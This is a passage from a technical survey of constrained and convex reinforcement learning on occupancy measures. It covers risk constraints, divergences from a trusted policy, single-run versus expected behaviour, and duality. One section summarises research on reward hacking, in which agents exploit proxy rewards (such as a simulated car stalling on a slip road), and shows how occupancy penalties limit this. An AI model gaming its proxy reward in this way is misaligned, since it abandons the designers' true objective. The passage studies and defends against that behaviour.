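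Many requirements that fail the first question can be repaired with an idea from the reward machine, another formalism in their list. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, which change with the agent's transitions and determine the current reward function. Adding the internal state to the agent's state lets d record the relevant history. For "site 2 before site 3", three internal states are enough: neither site yet, site 2 came first, and site 3 came first. The patrol then has seven states instead of three, and the requirement becomes a cap on the mass of the states marked "site 3 came first".

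To constrain the probability of ever reaching a bad state, a designer only needs to add a flag to the state that switches on at the first visit and stays on. With discounting, a first visit at step τ puts a total weight of γ^τ on flagged states. The expected weight on flagged states is therefore the probability of reaching the bad state before the run ends, if each run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. Later accidents count for less. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Over a finite horizon of T steps, a designer can avoid this by counting only the steps on which the flag switches on. The expected share of such steps, multiplied by T, is the exact probability of reaching the bad state within the horizon.

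The long-run version is unreliable here because its flow equations leave out the initial distribution. A d with no mass on a flagged hazard can satisfy them even if the agent has to cross that hazard before reaching its long-run behavior.

Order also matters for constraints on consecutive steps, which *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* includes among its constraint types. The frequency of moves from state s to state s′ is Σₐ d(s, a)P(s′ | s, a), which is linear in d, but how often one action follows another isn't a function of d. An agent with one state and two actions can have the same d whether it alternates between the actions or uses each in long stints. Limiting wear from constant switching therefore requires including the last action in the state.

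Adding information to the state can greatly increase the number of states. A state that records the current site and the set of sites visited so far takes up to n·2ⁿ⁻¹ values for n sites, which is 12 for the patrol and more than 10 million for 20 sites. Requirements on the total cost of a single run need a running total in the state, which multiplies the number of states by the number of possible totals.

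### Linear constraints in disguise

The simplest safety constraint on d limits the share of time spent in a region B by requiring Σ_{s∈B} d(s) ≤ b. Qin and colleagues describe safety as the special case in which all the density lies in safe states, which corresponds to b = 0 when B is the set of unsafe states. Their density omits the factor 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, a density bound of 5 corresponds to a share of 0.05.

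A limit on a ratio looks non-linear. If c counts incidents and u counts deliveries, "at most b incidents per delivery" reads

Σ c(s, a)d(s, a) / Σ u(s, a)d(s, a) ≤ b.

The ratio Σ cd / Σ ud is not a convex function of d in general. But if the denominator is positive, multiplying both sides of Σ cd / Σ ud ≤ b by it gives Σ (c − bu)d ≤ 0, which is linear in d. The same step turns a cap on the probability of an action in a given state, π(a | s) ≤ b, into d(s, a) ≤ b·d(s). If the agent never visits a state, both sides are zero, so the constraint does not restrict the policy there.

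A requirement to treat groups equally is linear if it compares totals. Suppose a system receives repair requests from two districts and accepts or refuses each one. Limiting the difference between the districts' expected total benefits to ε takes two linear constraints, one for each sign of the difference.

Equal acceptance rates are harder to express, because each rate is a ratio with its own denominator. If the policy cannot influence how often each district sends requests, the denominators are constants and the constraint is linear. Otherwise, the constraint may not be convex. Suppose district A sends 90% of the requests under one policy, and the system accepts 20% from each district. Under another policy, A sends 10% and the system accepts 80% from each. Both policies satisfy the constraint, but the average of their occupancy measures violates it, because the system then accepts 26% of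 A's requests and 74% of B's.

### Variance and conditional value at risk

A designer may worry about occasional expensive steps more than about the average cost. One way to express this is a ceiling on the variance of the cost per step,

Var(d) = Σ c²d − (Σ cd)².

The first term is linear in d and the second subtracts a convex function, so the variance is concave and a ceiling on it is not a convex constraint. With a cost of 1 at site 1 and 0 elsewhere, a robot that always stays at site 1 or always stays at site 2 has zero variance, while one that divides its time equally between them has a variance of 0.25. A ceiling of 0.1 allows the robot to spend a share of its time at site 1 that is below about 0.113 or above about 0.887, but not in between.

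The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost of the most expensive β share of steps. It also has a formula as a minimum:

CVaR(d) = min over t of { t + (1/β) Σ d(s, a) max(c(s, a) − t, 0) }.

For each fixed threshold t, the expression in braces is linear in d. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so a ceiling on CVaR is not convex either. Suppose the patrol robot's cost per step is 4 at site 1, 0 at site 2 and 10 at site 3, and β = 0.1. Time shares of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.96, 0.04) both give a CVaR of 4. Their equal mixture, (0.5, 0.48, 0.02), gives 5.2, because the worst tenth of its time consists of a 0.02 share at a cost of 10 and a 0.08 share at a cost of 4.

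Fixing t solves the problem. The expression in braces changes slope only where t equals one of the costs, so one of them always minimizes it, and the designer needs to try only those values. With a ceiling of 4 in the example, t = 0 gives the linear constraint 4d1 + 10d3 ≤ 0.4, t = 4 gives d3 = 0, and t = 10 gives a constraint that no d satisfies. The acceptable region is the union of the first two. If the robot earns 1 per step at site 1, the best share of that site is 0.1 under the first constraint and 1 under the second, so the designer keeps the second. With m distinct costs and K such ceilings, the designer may have to solve up to mᴷ linear programs.

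The variance has the same structure. It is the minimum over m of Σ (c − m)²d, so fixing a target m for the mean cost also gives a constraint that is linear in d. However, m can be any number in the range of costs.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use this approach for CVaR and a wider family of risk measures. They work with rewards, so their constraint puts a lower bound on the average of the worst rewards. It replaces the reward r by t − (1/β) max(t − r, 0). They prove that the policy and all the thresholds can be chosen together, and that each threshold only needs to range between the smallest and largest reward. For fixed thresholds, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP, so an existing algorithm can solve it. Finding the best thresholds is still a non-convex problem.

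Applying the risk measure to the occupancy measure d, rather than to total return as in much earlier work, limits the share of bad steps pooled over all runs and times. The two robots that spend half their time at site 1 and half at site 3 have the same CVaR per step, even though one has runs that are bad throughout. The CVaR of total return would distinguish the two, but it is not a function of d.

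### Staying close to a trusted policy

Many designers already have a policy they trust, such as a conventional controller or a record of human behaviour, and want a new policy to stay near it. Several common distances have the form

D(d‖d₀) = Σ d₀(s, a) φ(d(s, a)/d₀(s, a)),

with a convex function φ that is zero at 1. Each term is then convex in d(s, a), and so is the sum. Setting φ(u) = u ln u gives the KL divergence, φ(u) = (u − 1)² the chi-squared divergence, and φ(u) = |u − 1|/2 the total variation distance. The entropy floor is a special case, because the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over n states is ln n − H(d).

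The three distances treat rarely visited states very differently. Suppose the trusted patrol has site shares of (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), and the designer sets each cap so that site 1's share could rise to 0.6.

| Distance | Cap | Highest share of site 1 | Highest share of site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.110 |
| KL | 0.0201 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Chi-squared | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.030 |

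A cap on total variation lets the robot visit the rare site up to eleven times as often as the trusted policy does, while a cap on KL or chi-squared divergence allows about three or four times as often. If the trusted policy never visits a state, a KL or chi-squared cap forbids the robot from visiting it at all, because the divergence would be infinite. This is useful if the state is dangerous, but it also rules out improvements that require visiting such states.

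A cap on the total variation distance between d and d₀ can be written with linear constraints. The distance equals the largest difference d(A) − d₀(A) over all sets A of state-action pairs, so the cap is one linear inequality per set. Adding one auxiliary variable per state-action pair to the linear program avoids listing an inequality for every set.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how close states are to each other. It is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to turn d₀ into d by moving mass between states, where the designer chooses the distance between each pair of states. If sites 1 and 2 are 1 metre apart and site 3 is 10 metres from both, shifting 0.1 of the robot's time from site 1 to site 2 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, and shifting it to site 3 gives 1. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is convex because averaging two transport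 plans gives a valid plan for the average of their targets. In a finite process, a cap on it can be written as linear constraints by adding the transport plan to the program, which requires one variable for each pair of states.

A requirement to keep a minimum distance from a policy known to be bad fails the test for the same reason as a requirement that skills differ by a minimum amount. Suppose the bad patrol divides its time equally among three sites. A robot that stays at one site is as far from that patrol as possible, but an equal mixture of three such robots, one per site, is exactly the bad patrol.

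### A penalty on actions alone

A common alternative compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state and averages the result over the states the new policy visits:

K(d) = Σ d(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s)).

It may seem that this cannot be convex in d, because π itself is a ratio, d(s, a)/d(s). But substituting the ratio gives

K(d) = Σ d(s, a) ln[ d(s, a) / (d(s)π₀(a | s)) ].

Each term has the form x ln(x/y), where x = d(s, a) and y = d(s)π₀(a | s) are both linear in d. It remains to show that x ln(x/y) is convex in the two variables together. Take two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). The function u ln u is convex, so applying its definition to x₁/y₁ and x₂/y₂, with weights y₁/(y₁ + y₂) and y₂/(y₁ + y₂), and then multiplying by y₁ + y₂ gives

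(x₁ + x₂) ln[(x₁ + x₂)/(y₁ + y₂)] ≤ x₁ ln(x₁/y₁) + x₂ ln(x₂/y₂).

If we first scale the two points by w and 1 − w, the logarithms on the right don't change and the inequality becomes the definition of convexity. So K is convex in d, and an upper bound on K is a convex constraint.

*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* uses this quantity as a penalty with weight α, to make a student policy π imitate a teacher π₀. The penalty amounts to replacing the reward r by r − α ln(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)), which a standard algorithm can maximise. If the teacher chooses actions uniformly at random, the penalty becomes the usual entropy bonus, which rewards the student for acting randomly.

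Keeping actions close doesn't necessarily keep d close. Splitting the logarithm shows that KL(d‖d₀) equals K(d) plus the KL divergence between the state shares, so K(d) is never the larger of the two. In the other direction, a discounted d is the distribution of the last state-action pair of a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole runs is K(d)/(1 − γ), because the transition probabilities cancel. Discarding everything except the last pair cannot increase it. Together,

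K(d) ≤ KL(d‖d₀) ≤ K(d)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 the two ends differ by a factor of 100. K(d) can be much smaller than KL(d‖d₀), as in a slow patrol of three sites. The trusted robot stays where it is with probability 0.99 and moves to each other site with probability 0.005, so in the long run it spends equal time at each. The new robot leaves site 1 with probability only 0.002 and moves to site 1 from each of the others with probability 0.01. Its actions hardly differ from the trusted robot's, and K(d) is about 0.004 nats. But it spends 5/6 of its time at site 1 instead of 1/3, and KL(d‖d₀) is about 0.54 nats.

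### Occupancy constraints against reward hacking

Designers often cannot write down the reward they care about, so they train the agent on a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when the agent does well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it relative to a base policy. A proxy counts as reasonable if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy does. The correlation requirement excludes a proxy that is the negative of the true reward, for example. But the requirement concerns only the base policy's behaviour, so the two rewards can still differ by any amount in states that the base policy rarely visits.

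Their main theorem bounds the damage from a policy with occupancy measure d. Let G be its gain in average true reward over the base policy, and G′ its gain in proxy reward. Let σ and σ′ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under d₀. If the policy never visits a pair that the base policy doesn't, then

G/σ ≥ (1/ρ) [ G′/σ′ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(d‖d₀)) ].

The proof rescales the true reward to Z and the proxy to Z′, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under d₀. The part of Z′ that is uncorrelated with Z under d₀ is Z′ − ρZ, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² there. Its mean under d is therefore Σ (d − d₀)(Z′ − ρZ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the absolute value of this sum by √(1 − ρ²) times √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

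A cap on the chi-squared divergence thus gives a guarantee for a linear objective that the designer doesn't trust. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a penalty, maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ′√(1 − ρ²). Because √χ² is a weighted Euclidean norm of d − d₀, it is also convex in d.

In the patrol example, suppose the base policy has shares (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and the true rewards at the three sites are 1, 0 and −5. The proxy matches the true reward at the first two sites but gives 2 at site 3. Because the base policy spends little time at site 3, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is still about 0.43. A robot that maximises the proxy stays at site 3 and earns a true reward of −5, against 0.45 for the base policy. With the penalty, the best shares are about (0.959, 0, 0.041), and the true reward is about 0.76. The theorem guarantees only 0.62.

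Maximising the bound never leads to reward hacking, because the base policy itself makes the bound zero. But zero may be the highest value any policy can reach, in which case the theorem guarantees no improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a process in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

They also prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot give the same protection. For any divergence of the form used above, and any increasing function of its average over visited states, there is a process where some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. The proof uses slow transitions, as in the slow patrol. The base policy leaves a good state with probability 1 − γ per step, and the other policy leaves with probability 2(1 − γ). As γ approaches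 1, their action probabilities become almost identical, but the second policy's share of time in the good state is a third lower. The proof chooses the process to suit the penalty, so a strong enough action penalty might still work in a given process.

For ordinary training of language models on human preferences, the distinction between occupancy and action divergences disappears. If the whole response counts as one action, γ is zero and the two are equal. If each token is an action and the state is the text so far, the KL divergences agree up to the factor 1 − γ. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to differ when developers train language models over several turns or with tools. For KL, whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including the tools' replies, the last state-action pair still contains the whole run, and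 the upper bound K(d)/(1 − γ) holds with equality even when the replies are random.

The experiments cover five environments, each with its own base policy:

- In traffic control, automated cars merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In pandemic mitigation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits some political costs. The base policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used during COVID-19.
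- In glucose monitoring, the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy puts the cost of insulin first, while the true reward measures the patient's health. The base policy imitates a conventional controller.
- In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The base policy is a model fine-tuned on example responses.
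- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy comes from training on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

A classifier trained to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's is used to estimate the ratio d/d₀. A standard algorithm then maximises the proxy reward minus a term that grows with this ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

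| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
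| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent hacks the proxy in every environment. In traffic control, for instance, an automated car stops on the slip road forever so that cars on the motorway can keep their speed. Penalizing state-action occupancy works better than the matching action penalty in all four environments where the two differ. The difference is largest for glucose, where the action penalties don't improve on the base policy and the chi-squared occupancy penalty closes about 86% of the gap to training on the true reward. A slightly lower dose at each step changes the action probabilities little but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In traffic the advantage is small,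 and in the pandemic task even the best method closes only about a fifth of the gap.

Penalizing occupancy over states alone is less reliable. In the traffic environment, a chi-squared penalty on state occupancy barely improves on the base policy, while the action penalty does much better. The theorem covers the state-only version only if both rewards depend on the state alone.

The language-model task compares only KL and chi-squared. A separate model judged the responses against those of the base policy, and the median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of the five hacked the proxy, while the chi-squared runs stayed between 52.0% and 54.0%.

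These results look better than a designer could expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward. In practice, the true reward is unknown, and so is the correlation ρ in the formula for λ. In the glucose task, the state-action chi-squared method's median was −113.3 at five times the best weight, well below the base policy. The theorem rules out a result this bad for an exact optimiser at that weight, so either the classifier's estimates or the training must have failed.

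### The need for a trusted policy

All of these distances assume that a trusted policy exists. A new kind of robot may have none, and a policy that imitates careless drivers isn't a safe reference. The requirement also seems to shift the designer's problem from specifying a reward to finding a trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar criticism of constrained reinforcement learning, where the designer must specify constraints and weights instead of a reward.

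One reply is that the reference can be mediocre. The theorem requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the reference's behaviour, and success means improving on that reference. The designer also doesn't need a formula for the reference, because the classifier uses recorded behaviour. A learned reward can get the required correlation from its training data. If its mean squared error over the base policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε.

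The experiments support this reply for driving, insulin and lockdowns, where controllers or human records already existed, and for language models, where fine-tuning on examples supplies a base policy. They support it less for the gridworld, where the base policy came from the true reward, which the designer is assumed not to have.

The reply is weakest when the reference policy never does what any better policy would need to do, because the chi-squared divergence is then infinite for every better policy. A total variation or Wasserstein cap would allow some exploration there, but without this theorem's guarantee. A designer with no reference policy can still cap the occupancy of dangerous regions or set a minimum entropy, but must decide which states are dangerous or how much entropy is enough.

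## A constraint on the average is not a constraint on each run

The occupancy measure d is an expectation over all the runs a policy might produce. A robot that works one shift has an empirical occupancy d̂, the share of time it spent in each place. If n robots each work a shift, their pooled occupancy d̂ₙ is the average of their n individual occupancies. The expected value of d̂ₙ is d for every n.

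For a linear cost, the expected cost of the runs therefore equals the cost of d. For a convex g, Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function) gives

g(d) ≤ E[g(d̂ₙ)].

The size of the violation, max(g, 0), is also convex, so it obeys the same inequality. The average violation across runs is therefore at least as large as the violation at the expected occupancy d, and it can be positive even when g(d) < 0.

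*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) sorts common objectives by whether the problem is the same for one run as for infinitely many. It is the same for maximising an ordinary reward, with or without linear cost caps, but differs for maximising entropy, imitating an expert, limiting risk and learning diverse skills. The equivalence for linear caps concerns only the average cost, so a single run can still exceed the cap.

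### Three patrols with the same expected occupancy

Suppose a patrol shift lasts three steps and starts at one of three sites, chosen at random. One robot stays at its starting site, a second picks its next site at random each time, and a third cycles through the sites. Each robot's expected site shares are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which have entropy ln 3, or about 1.099 nats, so all three robots satisfy an entropy floor of 1 nat.

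The robot that stays put has an entropy of 0 on every run, and the one that cycles always has ln 3. Random moves produce 27 equally likely sequences. Three stay at one site and have entropy 0, 18 visit two sites and have entropy of about 0.637, and six visit all three and have entropy ln 3, or about 1.099. The average is (18 × 0.6365 + 6 × 1.0986)/27, or about 0.668 nats, but only the six sequences that visit all three sites meet the floor.

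| Policy | Entropy of expected shares | Average entropy of one run | Single runs that meet the floor | Chance that ten pooled runs meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1.099 | 0 | 0% | 63% |
| Move at random | 1.099 | 0.668 | 22% | 94% |
| Cycle | 1.099 | 1.099 | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the ten robots start and move independently.

Runs vary in the same way under a linear constraint, such as a cap of 0.6 on the share of time spent at site 1. The expected share is 1/3 under every policy, which is within the cap. But the robot that stays put exceeds the cap in a third of its shifts, the random one exceeds it in 7 of 27, and the cycling one never does.

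These policies have identical expected site shares, so no constraint on those shares can separate them. Using the entropy of state-action pairs instead doesn't help. That entropy is ln 3 for both the robot that stays put and the one that cycles, and ln 9 for the one that moves at random, so the best and worst policies tie and the middle one scores highest.

### Ways to deploy an average of policies

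The gap matters most when an algorithm returns an average of several policies' occupancy measures, as game-based methods do because each round produces a different policy. For example, the policies "always go to site 1", "always go to site 2" and "always go to site 3" each spend all their time at one site in the long run, but their average occupancy measure is uniform and easily meets the entropy floor. One robot's behaviour then depends on how the designer implements the average.

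| Deployment | Long-run shares of one robot | Long-run shares of a large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one policy at the start | All at one site | Uniform |
| Assign each policy to a third of the fleet | All at one site | Uniform |
| Recover one policy from the averaged d | All at the starting site | Uniform |
| Draw a policy again at every step | Uniform | Uniform |
| Follow the three policies in turn, in equal stints | Uniform | Uniform |

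The third row may be surprising, since the standard way to recover a policy from an occupancy measure is to divide d(s, a) by d(s). The averaged d has mass 1/3 on each of "stay at site 1", "stay at site 2" and "stay at site 3". Dividing gives a policy that stays at the current site with probability 1, so the robot never leaves the site where it starts.

Redrawing the policy at every step averages the action probabilities. This works here because the three policies' action probabilities don't depend on the current site, but in general it can break a cap that every original policy met, as in the earlier patrol example. Long stints are safer, provided that each policy's long-run shares don't depend on where its stint begins. However, the robot neglects the other sites during each stint, so week-long stints leave each site unvisited for two weeks at a time.

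Another difficulty is that averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour. Wolf and colleagues criticise earlier guarantees for this reason and prove theirs for the final policy instead. But their constraint still applies to the expected occupancy, and the single policy "stay put" satisfies such a constraint even though every run violates it.

### How the gap shrinks with more runs

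Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials*, bound the loss from optimising the wrong quantity. Suppose a designer wants to maximise the average of F(d̂ₙ), where F is concave, but maximises F(d) instead. Suppose also that F changes by at most L times the L1 distance between two distributions (the sum of the absolute differences). With S states, T steps per run and probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

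4LT √(2S ln(4T/δ)/n).

The proof compares each policy's value on n runs with its value at the expected occupancy, and bounds how far the pooled shares deviate from their expectation. For the three-step patrol with δ = 0.05, the bound is about 69L/√n. The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so the loss is at most 2L, and the bound improves on this only when n exceeds about 1,200.

A shorter argument gives a much smaller bound. A site's share in one run lies between 0 and 1 and has mean d(s), so its variance is at most d(s). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. Summing over the S sites with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the expected L1 distance between the average and d by √(S/n). By Jensen's inequality, no policy has a higher average value on n runs than at its expected occupancy. The loss is therefore at most the gap between these two values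 for the policy chosen for its expected occupancy, and that gap is at most L√(S/n). For the patrol this is about 1.7L/√n, however long the shift. Neither bound covers entropy near the edge of the triangle, where its slope is unbounded and so no finite L exists.

There is also a floor under the gap. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, assume that f is strongly convex, meaning that f minus (c/2) times the squared Euclidean length is still convex for some c > 0. They prove that

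E[f(d̂ₙ)] − f(d) ≥ (c/2n) Σ Var[d̂(s, a)],

where the variance is that of a single run. The same argument works for site shares alone. Negative entropy has c = 1. If the robot stays put, each site's share is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, with variance 2/9, so the gap is at least 1/(3n). The true gap is 1.099 nats for one robot and about 0.11 for ten, and it approaches 1/n for large fleets.

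### Longer runs

Santos and colleagues show that, when the horizon is infinite, the difference between a single run and the average over runs fades only in some cases, because even a long run does not always average out its own randomness. Mutti and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that an infinite horizon would make this difference fade.

With discounting, the gap generally remains even if every run lasts forever, because most of the weight falls on the early steps, much as if the run were short. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps account for about 65% of the weight.

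With long-run averages, the gap disappears for stationary policies if the process is unichain, because the shares of almost every run then converge to the same d by the ergodic theorem. In other processes, such as the patrol, different runs can end in different recurrent classes, and the gap can last forever, depending on the policy. A robot that cycles or moves at random approaches uniform shares on a long run, but one that stays in one place never does.

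Santos and colleagues also added a little noise to their test processes so that any state could follow any other. This made the processes unichain, and the gap vanished for long-run averages but not with discounting. But the theorem concerns infinitely long runs. If a patrol robot stays put except for a 0.01 probability per step of slipping to a random site, it spends an equal share of its time at each site in the long run, but a 100-step shift has a 37% chance of containing no slip.

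### When a policy needs memory

Memory can improve individual runs even though it doesn't help with expected occupancy. Suppose the three sites lie along a corridor, with site 2 in the middle, and the robot can move only to a neighbouring site. It starts at either end with probability 1/2 and has a three-step shift. A robot that remembers where it started walks to the middle and on to the far end, so it covers all three sites every time. Without memory, the robot's move from the middle can't depend on where it started. If it tosses a fair coin there, its expected shares are uniform, like the first robot's, but half its runs return to the start and fall below the entropy floor of 1 nat. Its entropy per run averages about 0.868 nats, and no other policy without memory does better.

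*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) proved that deterministic policies with memory are sufficient to maximise the expected entropy of a single run, while policies without memory are not sufficient in general. The 2023 paper extends this to other concave functions. The proof treats each possible history as a state of a larger MDP and gives a single reward, F(d̂), at the end. This is an ordinary reward problem, so it has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy has memory because it chooses actions based on the history. A policy without memory has to use the same distribution over actions for all histories that lead to the same state at the same step, so it must sometimes choose wrongly when those histories require different actions.

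The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, but the policy doesn't need the order of past visits. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) shows that with discounting, the policy needs only the current state and the running occupancy, which is the discounted total of visits to each pair so far. This record is more convenient than the full history, but it doesn't reduce the number of states, because the order can generally be recovered from the discounted totals. Without discounting, plain visit counts are enough, and they take far fewer values. After 20 steps, the patrol has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of sites but only 231 possible sets of counts.

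With many states, even the counts become too numerous, and both groups prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard. Santos and colleagues use the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target k. Their agent passes through one state per number and decides at each whether to include that number. The cost is the squared difference between the total and k, which is smooth and convex in the occupancy. A run can have zero cost only if such a subset exists.

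The expected-occupancy version of the same problem is trivial. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 4, including each number with probability 1/4 gives an expected total of exactly 4. But no subset adds up to 4, so every run misses the target. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, so this proof does not show that small practical cases are intractable.

### Planning for the run in progress

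Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy for a single run, which uses memory, with the best policy for the expected occupancy. They tested both on three processes small enough to solve exactly, over 1,000 runs each. The first task was to cover three states evenly in six steps. The policy with memory did so on every run, while the other policy randomised in all three states and sometimes covered them unevenly. In the second task, the agent had 12 steps to match an expert that split its time 1/3 to 2/3, and only the policy with memory matched it exactly on every run. The third task was a five-step investment problem that scored policies by their CVaR at level 0.4. The policy with memory did significantly better because it could respond to its gains and losses so far.

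For larger processes, Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each action and concentrates on the promising ones. Each search starts from the current state and running occupancy, so the agent plans only for situations it reaches. They used 4,000 search iterations per step and ten runs per setting. The table gives the average loss on a single run, where lower is better. The larger environments are the standard tests FrozenLake (crossing an icy grid), Taxi (carrying passengers) and MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill).

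| Task | Random policy | Best for expected occupancy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, small process | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Coverage, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Coverage, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Coverage, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small process | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
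| Imitation, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Worst of three costs, small process | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

In the coverage tasks on the three larger environments, the policy that is optimal for the expected occupancy barely beats random actions, while the search beats them by a wider margin. The search needs a simulator of the environment, and the table of running occupancy becomes unwieldy when there are many states and actions. The search also minimises the average loss over possible runs, so a particular run can still turn out badly.

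### Robots that share a requirement

When several robots have to meet a requirement together, the best policy depends on whether they can communicate. Mutti and colleagues (2023) show that if a central controller observes all the robots, or one robot does all the runs in sequence and remembers them, the problem reduces to a single larger or longer run. A deterministic policy with memory is then optimal. If the robots run copies of the same policy without communicating, they may need to randomise to avoid all behaving the same way.

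For example, two robots start in the middle of the corridor and each makes one move. Under a deterministic shared policy, they go to the same end, and their pooled entropy is at most 0.693 nats. If each tosses a coin to choose a direction, they separate half the time, and their average pooled entropy is about 0.866 nats. If they communicate, they always separate and reach about 1.040 nats, which meets the floor. Giving them different instructions in advance works just as well.

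### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. For a large fleet, a constraint on expected occupancy can support a claim about the pooled behaviour, if the designer leaves a margin. Changing one robot's run moves the pooled shares by at most 2/n in L1 distance. A standard concentration result (McDiarmid's inequality) then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pooled shares of n independent runs lie within

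√(S/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

of d. Total variation is half the L1 distance. Suppose a fleet of patrol robots must keep its pooled site shares within a total variation distance of 0.1 from a trusted policy's, with 99% confidence. For 1,000 runs the designer has to train with a cap of about 0.024, and for 10,000 runs with about 0.076.

The runs must be independent for this to hold. If the designer draws one policy from a mixture and installs it on every robot, the whole fleet depends on a single draw, and adding robots doesn't help. Shared weather or a shared fault can have a similar effect.

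A linear cap supports only a weak claim about any one machine. If the expected share of time in a dangerous region is at most 1%, then at most 10% of runs can spend 10% or more of their time there, because more such runs would push the average above the cap (Markov's inequality).

A curved constraint guarantees even less about single runs, because only its linear consequences carry over to them. The entropy floor of 1 nat forces each site's expected share to be at least 0.139. A share cannot exceed 1, so at least 13.9% of runs must give site 3 some time. No stronger guarantee follows, because a robot that picks a site at the start with probabilities of about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14 and stays there just meets the floor, yet 86% of its runs give site 3 a long-run share of zero. A cap on the KL divergence from a trusted policy has the same weakness. If the trusted policy's site shares are uniform,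 a robot that picks its site uniformly at random and stays there has expected site shares with a divergence of 0, but its actual site shares have a divergence of 1.099 on every run.

A designer who needs a claim about one machine must state the requirement for each run. Santos and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1970 book by Derman, and cite late-1980s work by Ross and Varadarajan on limits that the average cost of each run must meet with probability one. It is easier to test the finished policy in simulation and count the runs whose own d̂ violates the constraint. If 1,000 independent runs contain no failure, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, as long as the simulator matches the real environment. The patrol that moves at random would fail this test within a few runs, since 78% of its shifts miss the floor.

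## Lagrangian and Fenchel duality for convex constraints

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises a reward and has no separate input for a constraint. Lagrangian duality turns the constraint into a charge on the agent. The charge per unit of violation is the multiplier, a number μ ≥ 0. (From here on, μ no longer stands for the distribution of the first state.) For the problem of maximising a concave f(d) subject to a convex constraint g(d) ≤ 0, the Lagrangian is

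L(d, μ) = f(d) − μg(d).

The Lagrangian L(d, μ) subtracts μ for each unit of constraint violation and adds μ for each unit of slack. The dual function D(μ) is the largest value of L(d, μ) over all d in the occupancy polytope.

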